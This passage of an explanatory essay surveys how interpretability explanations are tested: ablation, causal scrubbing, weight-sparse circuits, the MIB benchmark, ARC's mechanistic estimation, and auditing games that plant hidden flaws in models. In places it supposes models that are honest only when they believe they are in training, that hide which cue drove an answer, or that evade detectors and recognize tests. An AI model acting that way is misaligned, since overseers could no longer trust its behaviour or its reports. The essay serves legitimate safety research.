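Miller and colleagues show that two kinds of ablation can give different circuits without either being a mistake. They studied a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program, so the right circuit should have been clear. One connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection belongs in the circuit if ablation means setting it to zero, which destroys that information, but not if ablation means replacing it with its value on another input, which changes nothing. Three search programs seemed to make mistakes when scored against the circuit defined by zero ablation, but all three perfectly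 matched the circuit defined by replacement. A circuit score without a stated ablation is therefore as hard to interpret as loss recovered without a stated baseline.

### Causal scrubbing

Ablation tests whether the right parts are in the circuit, but it doesn't test what researchers say those parts do. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, introduced in 2022, tests both. Take the hypothesis that a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by working out the state and then looking up its capital. The test would go as follows:

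1. Researchers specify what information each part carries, for example that one part carries only the state. They also specify which parts are irrelevant.
2. They work out which prompts the hypothesis treats as interchangeable at each part. At the part that carries the state, a prompt about Houston can stand in for one about Dallas, but a prompt about Oakland can't.
3. They run the model on the Dallas prompt, replacing each activation with one from a randomly chosen interchangeable prompt. Irrelevant parts can receive activations from any prompt.
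4. They repeat this over many prompts and compare the model's performance with its normal performance.

If "Austin" stays as likely as before, the hypothesis passes the test. Gemma 2 2B also has a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. A hypothesis that omitted this shortcut would do worse, because the shortcut would receive activations from other cities.

Causal scrubbing can also detect the spare part in the toy OR gate. Suppose half of all sentences repeat a name, and the hypothesis is that only A matters. Setting B to zero leaves the model's accuracy at 100%. Causal scrubbing instead replaces B's activation with its activation from a random sentence. The model still gets every sentence with a repeated name right, but B now makes it answer "yes" to half of the others, so accuracy falls to 75%.

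A full test of an explanation follows each route through the network separately, and Miller and colleagues note that the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. At each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, information can pass through any one of 12 attention heads or skip them all. That gives 13^12, or about 23 trillion, routes, not counting MLPs or token positions. Researchers can group routes, but then they test a less specific hypothesis.

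Passing the test isn't always informative either. A hypothesis that treats no two prompts as interchangeable passes perfectly because nothing gets swapped, so researchers also have to report how much swapping the hypothesis allowed.

### Circuits in models trained to be readable

To make circuits simpler, Leo Gao's team at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

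The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right token a probability of about 86%. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits from ordinary models with the same loss on the training text. Ablating a circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

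In one task, the model must close text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text, where that output determines the closing mark.

| | Name completion, 2022 | Closing quotation marks, 2025 |
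|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small, an existing model | A new model with mostly zero weights |
| Circuit | 26 attention heads | Two neurons and two channels of one attention head |
| MLPs | Left intact and unexplained | Included in the circuit |
| Ablated parts set to | Average over similar sentences | Average over all training text |
| Performance | 87% of the logit difference | Nearly perfect |

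Each attention head in GPT-2 small has 64 channels, so the 26 heads in the 2022 circuit have 1,664. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, the newer circuits need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviour of roughly similar complexity. They also pass a stricter test, which uses averages over all training text that give the circuit no information about the task. But the tasks and models both differ, so the comparison doesn't show how much simpler an explanation of name completion in GPT-2 could be.

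The quotation-mark circuit is also one of the clearest cases. Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, and chose tasks that looked simple. The quotation-mark circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, six channels have 283 connections, and parts left out of the simplified account add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without knowing the task in advance.

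Gao's concession about randomly picked neurons also applies to connections, although more recent work is somewhat more encouraging. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. It also points out that the same weight can contribute differently to many circuits, so its role in one task doesn't fully describe what it does.

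The main limitation is that these are new models trained to be readable. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because modern processors are poor at skipping scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they say that fully interpreting a frontier model with this method will be infeasible.

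Researchers have tried to connect a sparse model to an ordinary one with "bridges", which translate activations between the two during training. When they changed the quotation-mark channel in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. The quotation-mark result shows that the two models represent quotation marks in partly corresponding ways, but the ordinary model may still use a different circuit, since one translated change tests only a small part of it.

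### Several explanations for one network

More than one circuit can pass these tests. In the toy OR gate, A and B are each sufficient circuits, yet they share no parts. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 argument by Méloux and colleagues that this problem may be fundamental, because several different circuits or high-level descriptions can match the same behaviour equally well. If so, a perfect score shows that an explanation is consistent with the tests but doesn't rule out other explanations.

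Lan and colleagues describe a real case, apparently the disagreement between research teams that Ayonrinde and Jaburi also discuss. The teams studied networks that learn group operations. In one such group, the elements are the ways of shuffling five cards, and the network must find the single shuffle that has the same effect as two shuffles in a row. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) argued that the network represents shuffles as matrices and multiplies them. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that it sorts shuffles into families called cosets. Both papers passed peer review, but their conclusions conflicted. In 2025 a third paper found both accounts partly correct, and concluded that they could not be compared directly because their experimental methods differed.

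A common reply is that several explanations can be right at different levels, and some pairs do fit together this way. For example, "The model finds the state and then its capital" is compatible with a list of neurons if the list shows which neurons represent the state.

Researchers can test whether two explanations describe the same mechanism at different levels, because such explanations should agree about any experiment that both cover. For example, a route from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a direct route from Dallas to Austin both explain why a model answers "Austin". But suppose researchers replace the activations for Texas with those for California. A model that relies only on the route through Texas should then answer "Sacramento", while one that relies only on the direct route should still answer "Austin". The two explanations are therefore competing causal claims, although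 a model may use both routes.

The two accounts of the group network fail this check as published because they contradict each other about the mechanism. The third paper's result suggests that each account described part of the mechanism, rather than all of it at its own level.

The reply also depends on how freely researchers may match the steps of an algorithm to a network's activations. If the translation between the two can be arbitrarily complicated, it can do some of the computation that researchers attribute to the network. Lan and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that such matching can become too permissive to be informative. Researchers therefore need to limit the translation before they run the test.

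### The MIB benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), fixes the tasks, models and ablations to make results comparable. It covers name completion, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions, in four open models with up to 8 billion parameters. It hides part of the test data from the researchers who submit methods.

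One part of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits. Everything outside the circuit takes its value from a fixed alternative prompt, and the score compares logit differences:

faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (whole model − everything ablated)

The benchmark measures faithfulness for circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the model's connections, and summarizes the results in two ways. The circuit performance ratio is the average faithfulness across sizes, and is higher for circuits that perform the task well. The circuit–model distance is the average gap between faithfulness and 1. The best possible score is 0, and doing either better or worse than the model moves a circuit's score away from 0.

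On name completion in Gemma 2 2B, one method has a performance ratio of 3.20, meaning that its circuits favor the right name about three times as strongly as the model does. The method may be useful for finding parts that help with the task, but its circuits reproduce the model's behavior poorly.

In November 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues) reported results from a competition based on MIB. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. These are the best circuit–model distances on some of the tasks:

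| Task and model | Random circuit | Best earlier method | Best competition entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Name completion, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.18 | No entry |

The methods clearly do much better than chance, but a method can have a distance of 0.02 even if its smallest circuits, the only ones a person could hope to read, fail completely. The distance is an average over the range of circuit sizes, so circuits with under 1% of the connections count for only about 1% of the score. If a method's circuits failed completely up to 1% of the connections and worked perfectly from 2% upwards, its distance would be about 0.015.

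Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit for name completion. The best method ranked a connection from that circuit above one from outside it 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Methods can therefore match behaviour closely without reliably identifying the right connections.

The choice of ablation matters here too. On name completion in GPT-2 small, one method had a distance of 0.03 when it searched with the benchmark's own kind of ablation and 0.29 when it ablated with averages instead. Using the same ablation to score every method makes the comparison fair, but favours methods that also search with it.

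MIB's other part tests whether researchers can find a variable from a proposed algorithm inside the model. For example, a model might calculate 17 + 25 by carrying a 1. If researchers replace the activations that represent the carry with those from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best method produced the expected answer 65% of the time at the best layer, and in Gemma 2 2B no method got above 44%. Either the carry algorithm is at most a partial account of how these models add, or the methods can't yet isolate the carry. On the easier science questions, where the variable was the answer itself, the best score in Llama was 100%. SAE features did no better overall than the model's own neurons.

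Arad and colleagues report that one team made substantial gains on this part using more flexible, nonlinear translations. Given the worry about permissive matching, it would help to know how well the same translations do on a network with random weights.

### Why the strictest tests give a score of zero

Gao doesn't list the metrics he means when he says that every current method scores zero on the strongest ones available. He does say in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that he would like circuits to pass causal scrubbing, or a better successor to it, without any loss in the model's performance.

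If a metric counts only explanations that preserve all of a model's performance, the score can be zero even when researchers know a good deal about the model. Suppose an explanation of a whole model covers 100 parts, and scrubbing each part preserves 95% of the performance that remained after the previous one. The model would keep 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, of its performance, so the score would be zero. It would still be zero if the figure for each part were 99%.

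The circuits from Gao's team are an example of the gradual tightening he has in mind. Their test uses averages over all training text, which is stricter than using averages over similar sentences but weaker than causal scrubbing. He also sees an incentive problem, because a stricter test may take a lot of extra work and produce a result that looks no more impressive than earlier ones. He proposes that the field give more credit for rigour.

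The reader who doubted that anyone could rule out hidden structure elsewhere in a model once hoped for good informal arguments instead of proof. That reader now thinks self-repair and negative heads make even those arguments hard in practice. An auditor who ablates a suspected mechanism and sees no change can't tell whether the mechanism was irrelevant or a backup took over. To look for the backup, the auditor has to ablate combinations of parts, and even the 26 heads of the 2022 circuit had too many combinations to test them all.

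## Whether an explanation predicts what the model will do

When researchers ablate part of a circuit and check the output, they test a prediction about an altered model. A safety team mostly needs predictions about how the unaltered model will behave on untested inputs. A circuit can pass every causal test on one kind of prompt and still not provide those predictions.

An explanation can support three kinds of prediction, and each needs a different comparison to show that the explanation did any work:

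| What researchers predict | Example | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The effect of an intervention | Replacing the activations for Texas with those for California makes the model answer "Sacramento" | An equally large change that has nothing to do with states |
| Behaviour on a new kind of input | The model will answer a harmful request written as a poem, although it refuses the same request in prose | A forecast by someone who knows only the model's past inputs and outputs |
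| A rate over many inputs | The model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a million | Running the model on as many requests as the same computing budget allows |

Success at one kind of prediction doesn't imply success at the others. An engineer might know from a model's logs that it refuses 95% of harmful requests, but not which ones it will answer. Another might correctly predict what happens after swapping Texas for California without knowing how often the model gets capitals wrong.

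### What a fair test needs

Researchers have to fix the prediction and its scoring rule before they see the result. Suppose a team tries 20 features that have nothing to do with refusals, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to predict them. If the features are independent, the chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, so a team that reports only its best feature could easily be reporting a coincidence.

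The test cases also have to differ in kind from the data used to develop the explanation. Testing a predictor on a random held-out tenth of the same dataset shows only that it works on similar material, and people want explanations mainly for unfamiliar cases, such as another language or a much longer conversation.

Finally, the prediction has to beat a black-box baseline, the best result obtainable from the model's inputs and outputs alone. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, someone who always predicts a refusal is right 95% of the time. Take 1,000 such requests, of which the model answers 50, and two invented predictors that look at its internals:

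| Predictor | Correct overall | Answered requests it finds | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts refusal | 95% | 0 of 50 | 0 |
| A | 97% | 40 of 50 | 20 |
| B | 94% | 45 of 50 | 55 |

Predictor A finds most of the failures but is only two percentage points more accurate than the constant guess. Predictor B finds even more failures but is less accurate than the constant guess. Overall accuracy barely reflects how many failures a predictor finds because refusals make up nearly all the cases, so researchers should report results separately for the requests that the model refuses and the ones it answers.

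Always predicting the most common response is also the weakest baseline. A stronger baseline is a classifier trained on the text of past requests to predict which ones the model refused. If this classifier also finds 40 of the 50 failures with 20 false alarms, predictor A may still rest on a correct account of the model's internals, but the test is not evidence that it does.

### A test with scrambled labels

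*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) followed rules of this kind in an intervention study of whether a language model makes use of whatever caused its answer when it explains that answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three open models with up to 8 billion parameters, this cue raised the share of answers matching the wrong option by 64 to 68 percentage points, from about 22%. Yet in three of the four models studied, the explanations gave the expert's view as the reason in at most 1.8% of cases.

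A model might still use the cue while writing its explanation but not mention it. If so, changing the model's internal representation of the cue at that stage should shift the explanation towards the new cue. Eftekharizadeh developed the tests on one set of questions, used a second set to make choices such as which layer to alter, and analysed a third set only once.

The most promising result came from a direction in the activations that identified the cue almost perfectly (R² = 0.95). Altering it had more effect than altering a random direction with similar geometry, so the result would have looked like a success with only that control. Eftekharizadeh then repeated the procedure with the cue labels scrambled, which gives a direction that carries no information about any particular cue. Altering that direction produced 61% to 76% of the original direction's effect.

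No method passed its own control in the three main models. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and scrambled interventions changed its activations by different amounts, which may explain the difference. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these models' use of the cue is "not established", because the models could use it by a route that the interventions missed. The models are small and the study covers one kind of cue. Still, the scrambled control revealed an error that a random direction did not, and it would be easy to add to most studies of this type.

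### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability could become a way of evaluating models, alongside tests of their outputs, if its claims met three scientific standards:

- Falsifiability: a test could show that the claim is wrong, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require.
- Reproducibility: researchers find the same mechanism when they repeat the analysis, and it survives small changes to the inputs.
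- Predictivity: the claim says what will happen under conditions that nobody has tested yet.

The main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. Spanish requires a gender, and the model chooses the masculine "El doctor". Suppose researchers find a neuron that determines this choice, and in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could respond to doctors, in which case the model infers gender from profession, or to men, in which case the neuron tracks gender as it should. Both descriptions are falsifiable, and both hold up whenever the experiment is repeated on similar data.

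The descriptions differ only in what they predict about other data. If the neuron responds to doctors, it should be active for "The doctor said she was tired" and silent for "The nurse said he was tired". If it responds to men, the results should be reversed. A team that removed the neuron to correct a bias without first running this test might instead damage the model's ability to translate sentences about men.

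Lee and colleagues also rate four families of methods against the standards. None of them meets all three:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model must work out a list of expert-chosen concepts before it gives an answer. A 2020 study of knee X-rays directly tested whether the model relies on these concepts by correcting them by hand, and the model's predictions noticeably improved. But experts have to choose new concepts for each task. Attention maps show which words a model drew on, but they tend to redescribe its behaviour without making claims that could be refuted. Sparse autoencoders are hard to reproduce because the features they find depend on their training data.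 Steering, which changes a model's behaviour by pushing its activations along a feature's direction, works on some inputs but fails or has side effects on others.

These ratings are judgements from a position paper, not measurements. The standards apply to claims rather than methods, so one method can produce both good and bad claims. For example, labelling an SAE feature "Texas" predicts little until someone specifies what should happen when the feature is ablated. The table is most useful as a warning that a method that does well on one standard may not do well on the others.

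Lee and colleagues give a hypothetical example of predicting behaviour on new kinds of input. Before anyone has noticed gender bias in translation, researchers see that a model's features for profession and gender overlap, so they write test sentences about female doctors to check for mistakes. The result would be strong if the model made mistakes on these sentences but not on a control set of equally unusual ones.

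Some results come close to a full test, which would require predicting the model's output. Cammarata's V-shape description correctly predicted which new images would activate a neuron, but it did not predict the network's answer. The probes that Smith and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 could detect whether unfamiliar requests were harmful, but not whether the model would comply.

### Explanations as estimates

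Predictions of rates over many inputs are easier to score, because running the model enough times reveals the right answer. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, bases its criterion for understanding on this. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The accompanying essay proposes that an explanation of a trained model amounts to a mechanistic estimate of its performance, meaning a number, such as its accuracy, that someone derives from the model's structure instead of from running it on samples.

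A mechanistic estimate can be very poor. If a model has to choose between ten options, an estimate of 10% accuracy follows from the structure of the task, and it will be far too low for any model that has learned something. The center's researchers therefore judge an estimate by its error at a given computing cost, and compare it with sampling, which means running the model on random inputs and averaging:

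expected squared error of sampling = variance of one output / number of samples

If a model is right 95.3% of the time, the variance of each right-or-wrong result is 0.953 × 0.047, or about 0.045. An accuracy estimate from 10,000 samples then has a typical error of the square root of 0.045 / 10,000, or about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate matches sampling, the black-box baseline, if its error is no larger for the same amount of computation.

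A single good estimate is weak evidence, though, because someone who guessed 95% without looking at this model would be off by only 0.3 percentage points. The Alignment Research Center therefore adds enough noise to the model's weights to change its accuracy a lot, and averages the squared error over many noisy copies, so that a constant guess does badly.

### The matching sampling principle

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) turns this comparison into a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. For every type of network there should be an estimating program such that, for any setting of the weights, some explanation lets the program meet these conditions at every error level ε:

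- The explanation is at most a constant number of times longer than the list of weights.
- The program takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what 1/ε² random samples would achieve.
- The program is mechanistic.

An explanation could satisfy the principle as stated so far just by giving the network's average output. The full version prevents this by splitting the input into two parts and requiring the program to estimate the average over one part for random choices of the other. For a network that reads sequences of numbers, the program might have to estimate the accuracy given that the first number is 0.7, −1.2, or any other value. There are too many possible values for a short explanation to list an answer for each.

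"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but roughly it means that the program must deduce its estimate and not generalize from examples. Suppose a network takes 20 bits as input, so it has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and the only available explanation suggests that its average output is 0. The program checks 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic program must answer 100 / 1,048,576, or about 0.0001, because it has no grounds for assuming that the other inputs resemble those 100. If the network does always output 1, the mechanistic estimate is badly wrong until someone supplies an explanation of why.

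Knowing a model's structure can reveal behavior that sampling would almost never find, even though sampling gets the right answer immediately in ordinary cases. Suppose a program flags an answer as catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then one in 10^18. Finding one by running the model would take around 10^18 samples, while someone who knows the structure needs only about three million to estimate the probability of each condition separately.

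The principle covers only the existence of a suitable explanation, so the center has a second version about finding one. In that version, a program would build the explanation as the network trains, using at most a constant multiple of the computation that training uses. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* outlines how this might eventually be used for a powerful AI system. Researchers would monitor training for new structure, convert that structure into advice for the estimating program, and use the program to estimate some quantity that matters for safety.

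The second version guarantees accuracy only on average over training runs, so the program could be badly wrong about a rare run that produced a dangerous model. The explanation also doesn't have to come with proof that it is correct. The center's researchers consider this acceptable because the explanation comes from observing the actual training, but a wrong explanation might go unnoticed.

### Forty bits for ten parameters

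Matching sampling is a practical standard, and a network could meet it without anyone fully understanding it. For full understanding, the Alignment Research Center uses surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much luck an explanation leaves in place:

total surprise = surprise of the facts checked in the explanation + surprise of the performance given the explanation

The surprise of a fact is −log₂ of the probability it had beforehand. If a weight was equally likely to be positive or negative, learning that it is positive carries 1 bit of surprise. Two numbers that agree to within 1 part in 2,048 carry 11 bits, since 2,048 is 2^11. Anything that follows by logic alone carries none. Researchers fully understand a model when the total surprise in their explanation is no greater than the number of bits of optimization that training used to select the model, because the explanation then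 contains no coincidence that training doesn't account for.

The smallest example has ten parameters. It takes two numbers, one after the other, and outputs the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two. It has two hidden neurons, each of which outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. Two weights connect the input to the neurons, four connect the neurons to themselves and each other from one step to the next, and four connect the neurons to the two output scores.

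A version built by hand shows the algorithm. Given 3 and then 5, it works as follows:

1. One neuron adds the input and the other subtracts it. After reading 3, they hold 3 and 0, because the second neuron's total of −3 becomes 0.
2. At the next step, each neuron subtracts its own old value and adds the other's. The first gets −3 + 0 + 5 = 2. The second gets 3 − 0 − 5 = −2, which becomes 0.
3. The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, or 2. The score for the second position is the reverse, or −2. The network picks the first position, where the 3 was.

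In effect, the neurons end up holding how much the second number exceeds the first and how much the first exceeds the second. The hand-built version is always right. The trained network's weights have the same signs but slightly different sizes, so it makes mistakes when the two numbers are almost equal.

To find out how often, the researchers plotted every possible pair of numbers as a point on a plane. The network divides this plane into six wedges. In each wedge, the difference between its scores is a₀ × (first number) − a₁ × (second number), where a₀ and a₁ are positive. In four wedges, it is enough to know which of the two coefficients is larger to be sure that the network is always right. The other two wedges contain the line where the numbers are equal, and there the coefficients have to match closely. The accounting is:

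| What the researchers checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 weights, and whether each of the 4 weights between hidden neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of 4 wedges | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to within about 1 part in 2,048 in each of 2 wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The same facts give the error rate. A mismatch of 1 part in 2,048 tilts each half of the network's dividing line by about 1/4,096 of a radian, so the two tilts add up to about 1/2,048 of a radian out of the 2π in a full circle. The network is therefore wrong on about one pair in 2π × 2,048, or roughly 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. A test on 13,000 random pairs would have a 37% chance of finding no errors.

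This calculation is nearly exact, so the model's performance adds almost no further surprise and the total stays at 40 bits. Storing ten weights at 32 bits each takes 320 bits, so the explanation is much more compact than the network. The Alignment Research Center thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimization that went into the model, since training probably had to make the coefficients almost equal. This is the weakest step in the argument, because the researchers did not measure the optimization separately and the total depends on judgements about what was likely beforehand, such as treating each sign as a coin toss.

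### From 32 parameters to 432

The explanation of the ten-parameter model checks every wedge, which doesn't scale to deeper networks. The number of such regions grows exponentially with depth, so the surprise of checking them would soon exceed the size of the weights.

The center's researchers next studied a model with 32 parameters that finds the second-largest of three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. They used approximate symmetries to let one check stand in for several. The resulting estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling. The researchers believe that they more or less fully understand this model, though they are less sure than with the smaller one. They also used what they learned to hand-build a version that is right 99.99% of the time.

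Researchers have not yet fully explained a model with only 432 parameters. It has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers, and finds the second-largest 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out approximately what five of the neurons do. One holds the largest number before the latest, and another holds how much the latest raises that maximum. Others use the maximum with one particular earlier number left out. This is a sensible way to find the second-largest number. For 3, 9 and 7, leaving out the 9 lowers the maximum to 7, while leaving out either of the others keeps it at 9.

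By many standards in this field, that would be a good explanation. The descriptions are clear, they follow from the weights, and a hand-built network of 22 neurons based on the same idea reaches 99% accuracy. But most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that nobody has untangled, and small errors in the approximations add up. The descriptions also don't lead to an estimate of the model's accuracy, so the Alignment Research Center counts the explanation as incomplete.

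The center has challenged other researchers to produce an estimate that matches sampling for this model. Several people have worked on it since January 2026 and posted partial results online. One accurately described the activations of four neurons using the largest number so far, the second-largest, and the time since the largest appeared. Another found that the model makes no mistakes if all inputs except the two largest are set to zero. These findings describe what the neurons do on examples, whereas the challenge requires deducing the model's accuracy from its weights. One participant was still working towards such an estimate.

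The baseline takes very little compute. One run of the model takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take under 30 million, which a laptop can do in a moment. Those runs are enough to estimate the model's accuracy to within a fraction of a percentage point. The difficulty of deriving the same number from the model's 432 weights shows how far the field is from doing so for a language model with billions. Language models can also do this task easily, so a full explanation of one would presumably have to cover something like it.

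Like the strictest causal tests, this standard can fail to credit useful partial knowledge. A safety team might care what one of the five neurons does but not whether accuracy is 95% or 96%. The center partly allows for this, because it treats sampling as a benchmark for progress and accepts that partial success could have practical uses.

### Networks that nobody has trained

The center has had more success with networks whose weights are random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to estimate the average output of such networks without running them. For example, if a single neuron's input follows a standard bell curve, and the neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Getting within 0.001 of this by sampling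 would typically take more than 300,000 samples.

For a whole network, the method summarizes the activations at each layer, using formulas and that layer's actual weights to compute each summary from the previous one. The simplest summary contains each neuron's average. A better one adds how much each neuron varies and how strongly pairs of neurons vary together. Larger summaries add higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the activations depart from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants takes more computation and, in wide networks, gives a more accurate result.

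In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling with the same compute when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower when there were four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed number of layers and small enough errors, the advantage grows in proportion to the width. Their proof covers a simpler class of activation functions than the one in most of their experiments.

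The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, their typical error was under 30%. Drawing 5,695 samples instead would miss such an event about 99% of the time, giving an estimated probability of zero. AI developers face the same problem when a model misbehaves only in very unusual situations. The problem is worse if the model can recognize a test. AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning contests, notes that a capable system is unlikely to fall for an obvious trap.

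These estimates don't yet work for trained networks. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares handling random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. Training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and the method would need information about which ones to track. It also assumes Gaussian inputs, and it often takes longer than sampling because the researchers have not optimized the code. When they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, ordinary training was slightly more efficient.

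Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invites others to improve on these methods, with at least $100,000 in prizes. In the first phase, entrants had to estimate average activations in random networks with 32 layers. Team Puffi reports an entry that analyses the weights for the first nine layers, runs a batch of inputs through the network, and uses the difference between the two results at layer nine to correct the final estimate. This is a sensible way to get a good score, but much of the entry's information comes from running the network, so low error alone can't define understanding.

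### Predicting without knowing the mechanism

People often make good predictions about things they don't understand. Babylonian astronomers forecast eclipses from repeating cycles, with no theory of gravity. A developer can measure how often a language model solves a certain kind of maths problem and expect the same rate next week. *Returning to ARC* (2026), by the executive director of the Alignment Research Center, notes that anyone can measure GPT-5.6's success rate on simple random maths problems, but nobody can derive that rate from how the model works.

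The usual reason given for making a mechanistic estimate, even though sampling is easier and predicts well, is that past behaviour is a reliable guide only while conditions stay the same. Suppose a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Every sample from training would show an honest model, and more samples would only make the developer more confident. An explanation of why the model was honest in training would reveal this condition and predict that the model would stop telling the truth once it believed training was over.

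Interventions also help distinguish understanding a model from extrapolating from its past behaviour. No one can predict from logs of a model's answers alone what will happen if the feature for Texas is ablated, because the logs contain no similar cases. Someone who can predict the effects of such changes, the model's behaviour on new kinds of input, and the rates of rare events is probably doing more than extrapolating. Success at only one of these is much weaker evidence of understanding, especially if the test inputs resemble the old ones.

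It is uncertain whether mechanistic estimates will ever work for large models. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's director thinks it very likely that good explanations exist for everything a computer does, but sees a less than 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network. The director gives about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete.

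### Explanations that nobody can read

People might not be able to understand even a completely successful explanation. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, because it is meant for a program to read. The center describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability. The summary of a talk titled *Low probability estimation* takes a different view, suggesting that the matching sampling principle might provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

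The disagreement is partly about words, but it has practical consequences. A person who reads an explanation may notice something they weren't looking for, such as a feature for flattery in a model that gives medical advice. An estimating program covers only the quantities someone has specified. To use one for catastrophic behaviour, people would have to write a program that recognizes a catastrophe, and a model more capable than that program might learn to evade detection. They would also have to specify which inputs to average over. That is easy when the inputs follow a bell curve or come from a board game, but nobody has a formula for the messages people will send to a chatbot next year. Wu and colleagues say they have not yet solved the case where inputs are available only as examples.

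Requiring explanations to be readable may rule out the only ones that are accurate enough. A 40-bit explanation of ten parameters already takes a page to set out. If explanations of large models can't be both short and precise, a safety team may have to choose between an explanation it can understand and a program that gives accurate estimates but is too complex to follow. The team could check the program's estimates for common events by running the model. An event with a probability of one in 10^18 is too rare to check this way, so the team would have to rely on how accurate the program had been for events common enough to measure.

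## Whether investigators can find a flaw planted in the model

People who inspect a new model before its release usually don't know what, if anything, is wrong with it, so they can't specify in advance what to estimate. An auditing game tests whether they could find out what is wrong. One team trains a hidden flaw into a model, and another team investigates the model without knowing what the flaw is and reports what it thinks the flaw is.

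These games appeal to researchers because the people who planted the flaw know the right answer before the investigation starts. Nobody has a true list of Claude's features, so researchers can check a description of a feature only against indirect evidence. Success in an auditing game is also hard to fake. If there are 1,000 plausible flaws, a team that submits one guess has a 0.1% chance of being right by luck, however convincing its story about the model's internals. Google DeepMind's interpretability team regards such a game as a test of whether researchers can understand what is going on inside a model.

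How strongly finding a planted flaw suggests understanding depends on the rules of the test. Investigators who can submit ten guesses, or who know that the flaw is one of two options, will succeed by luck far more often. The model also must not reveal the flaw when asked, because then anyone could find it. And if every model tested has a flaw, the test can't measure whether investigators would raise false alarms about a harmless model.

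### A model with a hidden objective

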